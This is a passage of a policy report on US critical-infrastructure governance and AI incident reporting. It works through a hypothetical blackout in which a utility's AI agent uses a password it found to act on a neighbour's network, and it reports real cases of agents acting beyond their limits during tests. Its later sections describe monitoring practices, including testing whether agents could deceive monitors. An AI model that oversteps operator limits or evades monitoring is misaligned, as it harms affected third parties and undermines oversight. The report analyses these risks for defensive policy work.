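The fate of the older industry advisory body, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), is much better documented. DHS set it up in 2006 as the legal framework for the sector councils. In certain circumstances, it exempted the councils from the rules on open meetings and public records so that companies could discuss their weaknesses with officials in private. CISA announced the charter's renewal in its *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter*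 (2024), eight days after DHS published the AI framework. On 13 March 2025, DHS terminated CIPAC under an order from Trump to reduce the federal bureaucracy.

This removed the provisions for confidential discussion but left the partnerships in place. Some observers feared that companies would share less, while others hoped for a better replacement. The next Secretary, Kristi Noem, said in April 2025 that she would reinstate the council in a more "action oriented" form. DHS published its notice of a successor, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), on 1 July 2026. During the gap of more than 15 months, companies were deploying more capable agents.

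ANCHOR-CI brings together sector, cross-sector, regional and industry councils that advise the Secretary through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that the members are infrastructure operators, government officials and organisations with direct responsibility for security. They could include a frontier developer, but there is no obvious place for the civil society groups that had a role under the AI framework.

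A utility is more likely to disclose an unpatched control system in a private meeting than in a public one. But when companies privately advise the government on requirements it might impose on them, the public cannot tell whether they are warning about a danger or arguing against an expense. Press reports before the launch suggested that the new system would allow more open meetings and records than CIPAC had, which would help if the councils make use of it.

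CISA has also proposed new "joint action plans", which agencies and infrastructure operators would write in a working group. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, described the group in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. The group would identify the sectors that matter most to public safety, national security and the economy, and examine where adversaries already have access to networks. Andersen wanted to concentrate on recovering quickly, since no organisation can prevent every attack. This approach also suits AI agents, because an operator may be unable to predict what an agent will do but can practise running the grid without it.

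### How industry divides the same work

CoSAI's industry framework of May 2026 divides an AI system into five layers and assigns accountability for each. The top layer covers business rules and use, and below it are information, the application, the platform that runs the application, and the model's supplier. Requirements pass down through the layers, so a regulator's rule for electricity companies would first reach the power company, which would then have to work out what it needed from its suppliers.

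CoSAI lists concrete duties for eight kinds of participant. Three of them correspond roughly to roles in the DHS framework.

| Role in the DHS framework | Closest role in CoSAI's | Duties that CoSAI assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | AI platform provider | Secure the infrastructure; provide tools for controlling access; notify customers of incidents on the platform |
| AI developers | Model provider | Test the model's security and safety; document its origin and intended use; disclose vulnerabilities |
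| Infrastructure owners and operators | AI system governance | Set acceptable levels of risk; keep a register of risks with a named owner for each; plan for incidents |
| Civil society | None | None |
| Public sector | None specifically for government | None for government as such; an agency that uses AI would have the same duties as other users |

The last two rows show how the purposes differ. CoSAI wrote its framework for organisations that build, sell and use AI, so it helps them work out their contracts but gives outsiders no role in checking the result.

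One of CoSAI's examples assigns responsibility for each kind of text that goes into a model. On a managed platform, where a supplier runs the model and the customer builds the application, the customer is responsible for users' requests and the agent's standing instructions. Responsibility for retrieved documents is shared. The supplier of the agent software is responsible for the prompts that guide planning and tool use, and the model's supplier is responsible for built-in safety prompts.

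In the blackout, the power company would therefore be responsible for the instruction to stay on its own network. If the agent found the gateway password in a document it retrieved, responsibility for that document would be shared. If the power company had bought a finished application instead, the application's developer would be responsible for the standing instructions and the retrieved documents. This division is more precise than calling the power company an "operator", because the company's duties depend on what it bought. But most of its managers probably could not say which of these arrangements they have, and many companies use several at once.

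The framework also shows how hard it is to keep such a scheme consistent. Its summary table for rented infrastructure marks every layer as both "customer-owned", meaning that the customer is fully accountable, and "provider-managed", meaning that the provider owns and operates it. A more detailed list makes better sense, assigning the operating system, the software that runs the model, and the guardrails to the customer, and computing power, storage and networking to the provider. A company that copied only the summary into a contract would give every layer two owners, which CoSAI set out to prevent.

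CoSAI's most useful guidance is on the evidence each party should keep. It says an organisation whose agents work largely on their own should test the agents' kill switch every month or after each deployment, review their permissions regularly, and keep full logs of their actions. An auditor could ask to see all of this, and it would be easier to check than a claim that a company had "deployed AI responsibly".

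CoSAI leaves the consequences of a failure to laws, contracts and company policy, and it advises companies to specify penalties and remedies in their contracts. That is reasonable for a trade group with no power to punish anyone, but it means the neighbour's customers have to rely on the law.

### Whether the AI information-sharing centre exists

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC dedicated to AI security. It assigned DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to set up the centre, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The government does not appear to have launched it. In February 2026, Andersen described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A month later, CNAS (2026) still described the centre as something the plan called for.

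In October 2025, the International Association of Certified ISAOs, a private organisation based at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, opened its own "AI-ISAC", according to the press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025). It is not the government's centre, so sending it a report does not necessarily inform CISA.

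Trump's executive order of June 2026 led to a related body called Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and that it collects and checks software vulnerabilities that AI models have found, then helps get them fixed. This is valuable because AI can find flaws faster than companies can repair them. But Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, while in the blackout an agent used a valid password to do something it should not have done.

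CISA has had a more suitable channel since January 2025, when it published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) reports that about 150 specialists from government and industry worked on the playbook and held two exercises to practise responding to incidents. Its checklist covers what happened, how it was detected, and which AI systems and users it affected. The power company could use the checklist to email CISA a report, but it does not have to.

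CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that in November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force was still discussing how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. This was sixteen months after the Action Plan, and the centre was supposed to help solve that problem.

Infrastructure companies have also organised themselves through the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which had nearly 50 member companies in six sectors, including large utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern Company, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that on 25 November 2026 the alliance announced that chief executives from six more sectors had joined and published guidance on preparing for more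 AI-driven cyberattacks. It now covers 12 of the 16 official sectors, all except nuclear power, dams, emergency services and government facilities. The alliance exchanges information with the ISACs and sector councils, so it could quickly warn many operators about a faulty agent if the company running the agent was willing to tell it.

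## What have sector security plans achieved?

There is good evidence on whether sector security plans exist and are up to date, patchy evidence on whether companies do what the plans recommend, and hardly any on whether people suffer less harm as a result.

Most of the evidence on what these plans have achieved comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO can read an agency's files and ask why a deadline slipped. But it can only report what the agencies know about their sectors, and often they have known very little.

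It is now unclear whether sectors even have current plans. According to a February 2026 status note on GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), DHS said the government had paused implementing NSM-22, which sets the planning cycle, because of an order Trump signed in March 2025. Officials did not expect final guidance before June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to plan and carry it out. The two-year cycle may therefore still be official policy without anyone following it.

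### What agencies know about adoption

In 2014 NIST published a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a set of standards and procedures that infrastructure companies can use to manage the risk of cyberattacks. Its adoption is a useful test of what the sector plans have achieved because GAO has spent years asking the lead agencies of all 16 sectors how many companies use it.

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that 12 sectors had guidance on applying the framework, but no lead agency had measured how far companies had adopted it. The industry councils had no figures either, because they generally did not collect such details from companies. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) reported that two of the nine lead agencies had developed a way to measure adoption and two more had started developing one. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that,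 eight years after the framework came out, agencies had determined the level of adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and not begun in the other nine.

In its 2020 review, GAO made ten recommendations, nine of them for lead agencies to collect and report improvements across their sectors. By June 2026, GAO had closed eight of the ten as implemented. The Department of Energy had partly carried out the one addressed to it, and the Treasury's was still open.

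That record looks better than it is, because GAO can close a recommendation when an agency has asked about improvement but received no answer. In food and agriculture, officials sent companies several requests for information, revised their questionnaire and consulted the industry's council. In January 2025 they concluded that the extent of any improvement was unknown, because companies had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO still closed the recommendation because the officials had taken the steps it asked for.

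Where agencies did obtain figures, GAO describes them as follows.

| Sector | Whom the agency measured | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 146 utilities that volunteered for an assessment and two follow-ups | They used 38% of the recommended practices at first and 50% later |
| Defence contractors | Companies that completed more than one security analysis | An average improvement of 42% in the practices covered |
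| Health care | Hospitals that answered a survey | They had adopted 70.7% of the framework |
| Sectors that DHS leads or co-leads | Organisations enrolled in CISA's scanning service | A decline in known exploited vulnerabilities on the average network between April 2022 and June 2023 |

The water result also appears as a 32% increase, because 12 percentage points is about 32% of the starting figure of 38%. It covers only utilities that volunteered, 146 of the 264 eligible. Utilities that invite assessors back twice probably care more about security than those that never reply. The agency had no comparison group, so it cannot tell how much the volunteers would have improved without the framework.

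None of the figures in the table measures outages, losses or injuries. CISA's scans come closest to measuring harm, because they count flaws that attackers are known to use, but a network with fewer flaws can still suffer a serious attack through one that remains.

Counting attacks would not show whether a security plan worked. According to GAO, the energy sector accounted for 35% of the 796 cyber incidents that critical infrastructure operators reported to DHS from 2013 to 2015. If the sector reported more incidents after a new plan, the cause could be more attacks or more honest reporting, which a successful plan might well encourage.

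Agencies know so little mainly because they cannot demand answers. Defense One's *Agencies Must Measure Cybersecurity Improvements, Report Says* (2022) explains that they depend on surveys and on what industry groups share. Health officials also said that COVID-19 and a rise in ransomware had shifted their attention from measuring adoption. The Treasury told GAO that it had no authority to make financial institutions respond. In April 2025 the department pointed to a new sector plan under which working groups would measure progress, but by February 2026 it had not identified any steps taken towards sector-wide measurements.

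The Department of Energy would lead security work with both utilities in the blackout. It told GAO in April 2026 that it relied on indirect signs, such as voluntary self-assessments and regular contact with companies, to judge whether its sector was getting safer. By June it had provided no documents to support this.

### The first AI risk assessments

Biden's 2023 order on AI gave the nine lead agencies 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for elections. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024) compared each assessment with six activities that GAO had drawn from federal guidance and checked with experts.

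| Activity | Assessments that did it fully, out of 17 | What was missing from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Details such as sources or constraints |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Mostly the likelihood of each risk |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure combining likelihood with the size of the harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 | One assessment offered none |
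| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 | Seven did this in part and ten not at all |

The agencies described well what AI could do for their sectors, and DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses in their assessments. They were much worse at deciding which risks to address first, and only one assessment estimated how likely any risk was. An energy assessment without such estimates could mention agents that balance the load on a network, and recommend human monitoring and a kill switch, without indicating whether an agent crossing into a neighbour's network was a remote possibility or likely within a year.

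The agencies had reasonable excuses. They had only ninety days, the uses of AI were changing quickly, and there was little data on those uses or on failures. The DHS template that most of them followed also did not include likelihood. GAO did not name the sectors that did worse, because the assessments could contain sensitive information, so companies and the public cannot press a particular agency to improve.

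GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly complete its guidance and share it with every lead agency. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025, but in February 2026 GAO recorded a new estimate of 31 March 2027. The delay may matter less now because the executive order that required yearly AI risk assessments is defunct, and it is unclear whether agencies must still repeat them.

The framework on AI roles that DHS published in November 2024 does not fill the gap. CISA officials told GAO that it covers the size of a harm but not its likelihood. To learn whether companies have adopted the DHS framework, the government would probably depend on the same kind of voluntary surveys that have left it unsure whether companies have adopted the Cybersecurity Framework.

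### Pipelines before and after the Colonial attack

Pipelines are a good test of what assigning security roles can achieve, because officials had assigned the roles long before a major attack and the industry understood them. More than 3,000 companies operate over 2.7 million miles of pipeline in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security, including cybersecurity. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, oversees pipeline safety. Each company is responsible for protecting its own pipelines.

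The parent departments of TSA and PHMSA signed a general agreement on their roles in 2004, and the two agencies added an annex on pipelines and hazardous materials in 2006. In 2010 TSA issued a plan for responding to security incidents. Under that plan, TSA coordinates information sharing between government and companies, while PHMSA coordinates federal work with the affected company to restore service.

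GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) is based on a review of these documents and interviews with officials and four of the five main industry associations. The fifth, the Association of Oil Pipe Lines, declined to be interviewed. These four associations considered the agencies' roles clear, but the agencies had never reviewed the annex to account for changes since 2006. TSA also had not updated its incident plan to reflect newer cyber threats, new federal policies on managing incidents or changes to the terrorism alert system.

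The agencies began updating the annex in 2018 but paused to wait for GAO's report, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2019). They finished by February 2020. The new version clarified their lines of authority for sharing incident information and committed them to a review at least every five years. The incident plan, which companies would have needed most in an emergency, had not changed since 2010.

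TSA also lacked the staff to do its part. Its pipeline branch shrank from 14 positions in 2010 to one in 2014, according to BloombergQuint's *Watchdog Finds Significant Weakness in U.S. Pipeline Security*. By fiscal year 2018 it had six, according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*, or about one for every 500 pipeline companies. The number of security reviews varied from about 180 in one year to fewer than 40 in another. Operators of at least 34 of the 100 largest systems, which TSA rated as the highest risk, had not identified their critical facilities. GAO found that TSA chose where to send its reviewers using a method it had not updated since 2014.

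In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut down its pipeline, and the attack disrupted fuel deliveries across much of the south-eastern United States, as GAO's *Our Testimony to Congress on Efforts to Secure Oil and Gas Pipelines* (2021) describes.

The 2010 plan mostly assigned roles for after an attack. Those roles could not have kept the criminals out, which was Colonial's own job, and TSA had only advised companies on how to do it. When the fuel stopped, the White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response, although the plan had given the main coordinating jobs to TSA and PHMSA. This was sensible because the urgent problem was a fuel shortage, but a company that had used the plan to prepare would have expected those two agencies to lead.

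The largest change came after the attack. Until then, TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021) notes. TSA issued its first binding cybersecurity directive in the month of the attack. It required companies to name a cybersecurity coordinator, according to Business Insurance's *TSA hasn’t fully addressed pipeline cybersecurity issues*. A second directive in July required them to review the design of their systems' security every year, ExecutiveGov reports. Because TSA could act within weeks, its earlier reliance on voluntary measures was evidently a policy choice, not the result of a lack of legal power.

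By July 2021 TSA had also carried out 12 of the 15 recommendations from GAO's 2018 and 2019 reports, according to Industrial Cyber's *US GAO reports that TSA failed to address two pipeline cybersecurity related*. The recommendation on the incident plan was still outstanding. In November 2024 TSA promised a new version of the plan by the end of July 2025, as ITPro's *TSA failed to meet pipeline cybersecurity recommendations, says US government watchdog* reports. TSA told GAO that it was still revising the plan in December 2025 and expected to finish by June 2026. At the time of that update, the plan was more than 15 years old, and four and a half years had passed since the attack that best showed its weaknesses.

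It is much harder to tell whether the directives have made pipelines safer. They changed what companies must do, which a voluntary guideline could not. But attacks on the scale of Colonial are rare, so several years without another one would be weak evidence that the directives work. A better test would compare how quickly companies detect intrusions and restore service before and after the directives. TSA would need to collect that information from every company, including those that did badly.

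### Electricity and finance

In the electricity sector, the industry's own body asked for binding rules. In 1965 a power failure that started in Ontario blacked out more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry then created the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to run voluntary standards. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study by the research organisation RAND (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reports that some companies did not fully follow those standards and that NERC had no legal power to make them. NERC therefore lobbied Congress. The grid had its largest blackout in 2003, and a 2005 law then made the standards mandatory and allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke them.

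The reasoning applies closely to the neighbouring utilities in the blackout example. Utilities share electricity when demand is high, so one company that saves money on security can endanger the others. The other companies therefore have good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, including themselves. Companies in the industry draft the standards using their practical knowledge of the grid, and the federal government approves and enforces them.

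Having industry draft the standards also has a drawback. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 GAO review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices NIST recommends. Binding standards in one industry also do not necessarily allow the lead agency to assess the whole sector. Electricity has such standards, but the Department of Energy still could not document improvements across the wider energy sector, which also includes oil and gas.

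Finance is harder to judge because the Treasury has the least progress to show of the nine lead agencies in GAO's review, but payment companies built strict rules without the Treasury. After widespread card fraud, they agreed on 12 security requirements for every merchant, bank and processor that handles card data. A company may use a different safeguard if it can show that the alternative achieves the same purpose, which leaves room for new technology.

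The payment companies' weak point has been verifying compliance. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that some of the automated scanners used for this did not consistently detect known flaws. Merchants sometimes received certificates while serious weaknesses remained. A certificate from a poor scanner may be worse than none if it leads the merchant's partners to stop asking about security.

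### What RAND found in other regulated industries

Mitch and colleagues compared existing security regimes to learn how the government might get AI developers to adopt stronger security. The regimes cover electricity, payment cards, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, health records, classified information, defence contractors' data and cloud services for federal agencies. The researchers count seven regimes, although their overview lists eight. They chose regimes that all apply to private organisations in the United States but differ in who leads, what they protect and whether companies can opt out. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, though few of them worked at AI companies at the time.

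The study identifies four things a regime needs: a leader with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a means of enforcement. Regimes that were weak in one of these areas tended to have more gaps in compliance.

The evidence on verification is the most convincing, because in two cases auditors checked organisations that had previously assessed themselves. Health regulators relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of the federal rules on patient data. When they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found that many lacked basic protections for electronic records. The Pentagon let contractors declare their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules until audits in 2019 found missing controls, such as two-step login. It now requires many contractors to be independently assessed before they can win a contract. These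 results also cast doubt on the adoption figures GAO collected, several of which relied on companies' own reports.

Money and staff matter almost as much. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches increased. The programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies became so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. A demanding rule can lead people to bypass it if nobody has the capacity to process their applications.

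Rules also go out of date and can lapse. DHS did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants considered it irrelevant. The chemical security programme divided the work well, with each high-risk plant writing a plan to meet 18 security goals and the government reviewing it. But Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce the programme or reject a plant's plan.

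The researchers set out four models for frontier AI but do not recommend a single one. They rate the models by judgement because none has been tried on AI developers.

| Option | Who would run it | What a company could lose | Security RAND expects | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, set up by Congress | Money, through fines, or permission to operate | High | High |
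| Approval for federal use | An extension of the existing programme for cloud services | Government business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium with committees on standards and disputes | Its certificate and reputation | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nothing directly | Low | Low |

The choice of scheme depends on how dangerous policymakers think the models are. If they think the models could cause catastrophes, Mitch and colleagues believe mandatory standards may be justified, with inspections, quarterly risk reports and government teams that try to break in. If they expect less serious harm, a lighter scheme may be enough. Even the lightest scheme could give developers access to classified threat information, government hackers to test their security, and help with vetting staff.

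The White House Accord falls between the last two options. By RAND's criteria, the accord has some verification, through outside auditors, but hardly any enforcement.

RAND's options would also do more for the developer's security than for the neighbour's customers, because the study focuses on protecting models from theft, misuse and compromise. A developer could pass every inspection even if the power company gave its agent too many permissions and left a password where the agent could find it.

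### Which features go with better results

The evidence is strongest for enforcement. Voluntary standards left gaps in the electricity sector, and pipeline companies faced binding cybersecurity duties only after a crisis. The evidence for independent checks is nearly as strong, since they repeatedly found failures that self-reports had missed. Agencies also need enough staff to carry out the checks and a reason to update the rules before the next attack. Outside scrutiny helps but isn't enough, since the pipeline annex improved after GAO repeatedly asked about it, but the incident plan did not.

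Joint exercises probably belong on this list too. If officials had rehearsed a long fuel shortage before 2021, they might have learned that the Department of Energy would end up leading the response. But neither GAO's adoption figures nor RAND's comparison measures the effect of exercises, so the case for them rests on common sense.

All of this evidence is about what companies do. Mitch and colleagues say they could not draw firm conclusions about which regimes produce the best security, because there is little public data on how regulated companies perform. They also chose their cases for variety, so the cases cannot show how often a given feature succeeds.

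Sectors differ in other ways that could explain the results. Utilities depend on one another physically and already answered to regulators, while a small clinic may have no security staff. Binding rules also tend to follow a disaster or a run of incidents. If a sector then has fewer incidents for a few years, the rules may have worked, or the earlier period may have been unusually bad. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these explanations, and it is hard to see how a government could, since it would have to leave part of the grid without security rules.

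Binding rules would be easier to enforce on frontier AI developers than in health care, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas health regulators have to oversee more than a million organisations. A modest team of inspectors could visit each developer several times a year, but could not also visit every power company, hospital and bank that runs an agent on one of those models. Sector agencies would have to check those operators, and several of these agencies still cannot say how many of their companies follow guidance that NIST published in 2014.

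## Who raises the alarm in an AI incident, and who takes charge?

In the hypothetical blackout, the neighbouring utility's engineers would notice the problem first but know least about its cause. The power company's staff would see that their agent had cleared an overload. The developer, which is best placed to find out whether the model behaves this way elsewhere, would probably see nothing unusual. In the United States, who should report such an incident and who should decide how to respond depend largely on voluntary guidance, because officials are still designing a federal system for reporting AI incidents.

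### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often confuse three activities that need different arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, separates them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). The last row of the table adds examples from the blackout.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
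|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learn together and prevent harm | Keep authorities aware of incidents so that they can oversee safety | Contain the damage and repair it |
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all the participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
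| Parties | Companies, researchers and governments | Companies report to regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |
| Blackout example | A developer warns others that agents may use passwords they come across | The power company notifies an authority | The power company stops its agent and the neighbour restores power |

The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that if companies had to report every odd event, authorities would struggle to find the serious ones. It also expects companies to share less if telling others about a weakness could trigger a legal duty to report it. Both arguments are reasonable, though they come from companies that would have to do the reporting. But a regulator that hears only about disasters that have already happened can't spot a pattern building across several developers.

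The Forum also warns that a duty to report incidents doesn't ensure that anyone can respond to them. An authority could receive the power company's report within an hour and have nobody on duty who understands AI agents.

According to the Forum, the affected developer's technical, legal and security staff lead the response, with help from outside experts and, in serious cases, government agencies. That makes sense when an agent escapes from a developer's own test. In the blackout, however, the developer does not run the agent and cannot restore power.

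The Forum runs an arrangement for developers to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined the arrangement in March 2025. A company that receives information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or planning for incidents. This makes it easier for competitors to be frank, since rivals may not use their disclosures to build better products. The Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another.

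It is hard to judge how well this arrangement works because the Frontier Model Forum gives no figures for how many warnings companies exchanged or how quickly they acted on them. The Forum calls the first year's results "promising" and credits the arrangement with concrete safety improvements. It wants to add other developers and is exploring how to share information with governments. For now, a warning from Anthropic to OpenAI does not have to reach a utility or a public authority. In slides for NIST's May workshop, the Forum also said that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

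### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices that focus on control incidents. The agencies' full definition, as set out in the National Law Review, covers significant "uninstructed" actions by an AI agent that break explicit or implicit limits the operator set to define the task or keep people in control. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

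The limits need not concern computer security. The agencies' examples include agents that move physical equipment without permission, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to do what it did. This excludes prompt injection and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone deliberately trained into the model.

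The agencies drew the line there because federal law already defines cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. A control incident originates in the AI system. The distinction helps investigators. After a prompt injection, they would look for the attacker and block the route the attacker used. After a control incident, there may be no attacker, and they would need to learn why the model departed from its task and whether it would do so again elsewhere. An event can also be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without instruction.

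The type of incident may be unclear until someone has read the agent's logs, which the operator or its suppliers usually hold. It would be better to let people report an incident before classifying it, because requiring the right label first would lose valuable hours.

### What the ten practices ask of operators

CISA particularly had in mind unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The power company could also follow the practices, but it was not the main audience.

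To prepare for an incident, the operator gives each agent only the access it needs and makes sure it can stop the agent quickly. It should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their setup, which is more realistic than assuming that they will obey written limits. The operator also runs drills, brings in independent auditors and opens a channel for outsiders to report trouble. That channel would matter most to the neighbour, whose engineers might otherwise call a customer service line. Training or testing starts only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

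Two more practices concern detection. The operator defines what each agent may do, then monitors the model, the software that runs it, the host machine and the network. It can plant decoys that reveal when an agent has exceeded those limits. It must also keep agents away from the monitoring system and test whether they could deceive it. The security executive writing in TechRadar objects that these layers leave out the accounts, permissions and access tokens through which deployed agents act. His objection applies well to the blackout, where the clearest sign of trouble would have been an unfamiliar user logging in with a known password.

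When something goes wrong, the operator preserves the model and its logs, shuts down the affected agents automatically and pauses similar ones. People verify the main facts, and models from a different family cross-check them, since a related model might share the faulty model's blind spots. The operator also cancels the credentials the agent obtained, but only those the operator controls. Another affected organisation would have to cancel its own, and it can't do that until somebody tells it which ones the agent used.

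The only practice on recovery requires proof that the repair worked before agents resume. Operators check that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, they also have to avoid rewarding the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it better. Leaders then document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

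The last three practices deal with reporting. The operator notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised and shares timelines and transcripts with their responders. It then makes the legally required reports to CISA, police and other authorities. After that, the agencies ask it to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and list the systems it entered. Finally, the operator tells the public what it can, as early as feasible.

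The agencies offer little in return. ExecutiveGov reports that they drew on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models and on comments from a NIST consortium, and that later phases may say more about agents. They do not appear to have promised to answer reports within a set time, warn other operators or protect reporting companies from penalties. A developer would be giving evidence of its failure to two government bodies, one of them part of an intelligence agency, without knowing what they would do with it. Some companies will report anyway to stay on good terms with the government, but they would have a better reason to if the agencies promised to send back warnings drawn from everyone's reports.

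### Who at the supplier picks up the phone

More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society attended NIST's workshop on 14 May. They noted that evidence is scattered across suppliers and found that the way organisations buy AI can prevent them from getting that evidence. A utility that bought its agent through a reseller may have no contact at the developer and no contractual right to the developer's records.

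The workshop also identified practical reasons for settling these duties in advance. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that also works through connected services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same system can behave differently under similar conditions. Participants also warned that agents may fail faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. Whoever controls the agent's permissions therefore has to act first, even if another company understands the model better, and every supplier has to record evidence before anyone knows it will be needed.

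Keeping everything also raises a confidentiality problem, because the prompts and outputs that explain an agent's behaviour may contain trade secrets or customers' personal data. The neighbour would want a full transcript of the night, while the power company's lawyers might want to remove much of it. Participants saw this tension but did not resolve it.

NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response, examine how organisations keep and share logs, and set up a community of specialists to exchange lessons. It has set no deadlines for this work. Its guidance would only suggest contract terms, and a small utility has little power to make a frontier developer accept demanding ones. Large buyers, including the federal government, could insist on better terms and perhaps make them standard for other customers.

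### From a demand to an inducement

The Super Intelligence Force has tried twice to get developers to report incidents. In October it demanded immediate disclosure. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which cites Axios, the task force declared that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. It did not specify how it would check compliance.

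Speaking on television on 17 October about AI products that hack government or private websites, task force chair Jay Clayton told developers that "if your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He also said that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He gave the example of an incident in which Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department during tests. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent it from happening again.

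Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has the job of turning this demand into a system. CNA reported that on 12 November he described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. By then, developers had disclosed a series of incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A standard would help if it specified when the reporting period begins, which New York's law leaves largely to the company.

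At the same meeting, officials urged agencies to encourage companies to share information by limiting their liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg story. The officials believed that agencies' older standards for taking regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information. The account relies on one unnamed official's description of a closed meeting, and the administration does not appear to have published the advice.

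Without a text, it is unclear whether this amounts to a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for a company that meets a stated condition. Under aviation's safe harbour, an American pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator by reporting it within ten days to NASA, which doesn't punish pilots. The protection excludes crimes and accidents. A developer considering whether to report an incident in November 2026 knew none of the equivalent details, such as whether a report three months late would qualify or whether the protection covered serious damage as well as near misses.

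The advice also has limited reach, because federal agencies can decide which cases to pursue but can't waive California's penalties or stop the neighbour's customers from suing. Some protection is still worth offering, because the June suspension of Anthropic's models gave developers a reason to keep quiet about jailbreaks. But a company shouldn't be protected from the consequences of an incident merely because it eventually admitted to it. A better rule would reduce penalties for companies that report incidents promptly and increase them for companies that conceal them.

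CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the White House Accord milestones of 3 December, which do not include a date for the incident-reporting system. Congress may act separately. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### The 2015 law on sharing warnings

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies voluntarily share signs of attacks and methods of defence with each other and with the government. It shields them from some lawsuits and permits defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping laws. These protections last only as long as Congress keeps extending them.

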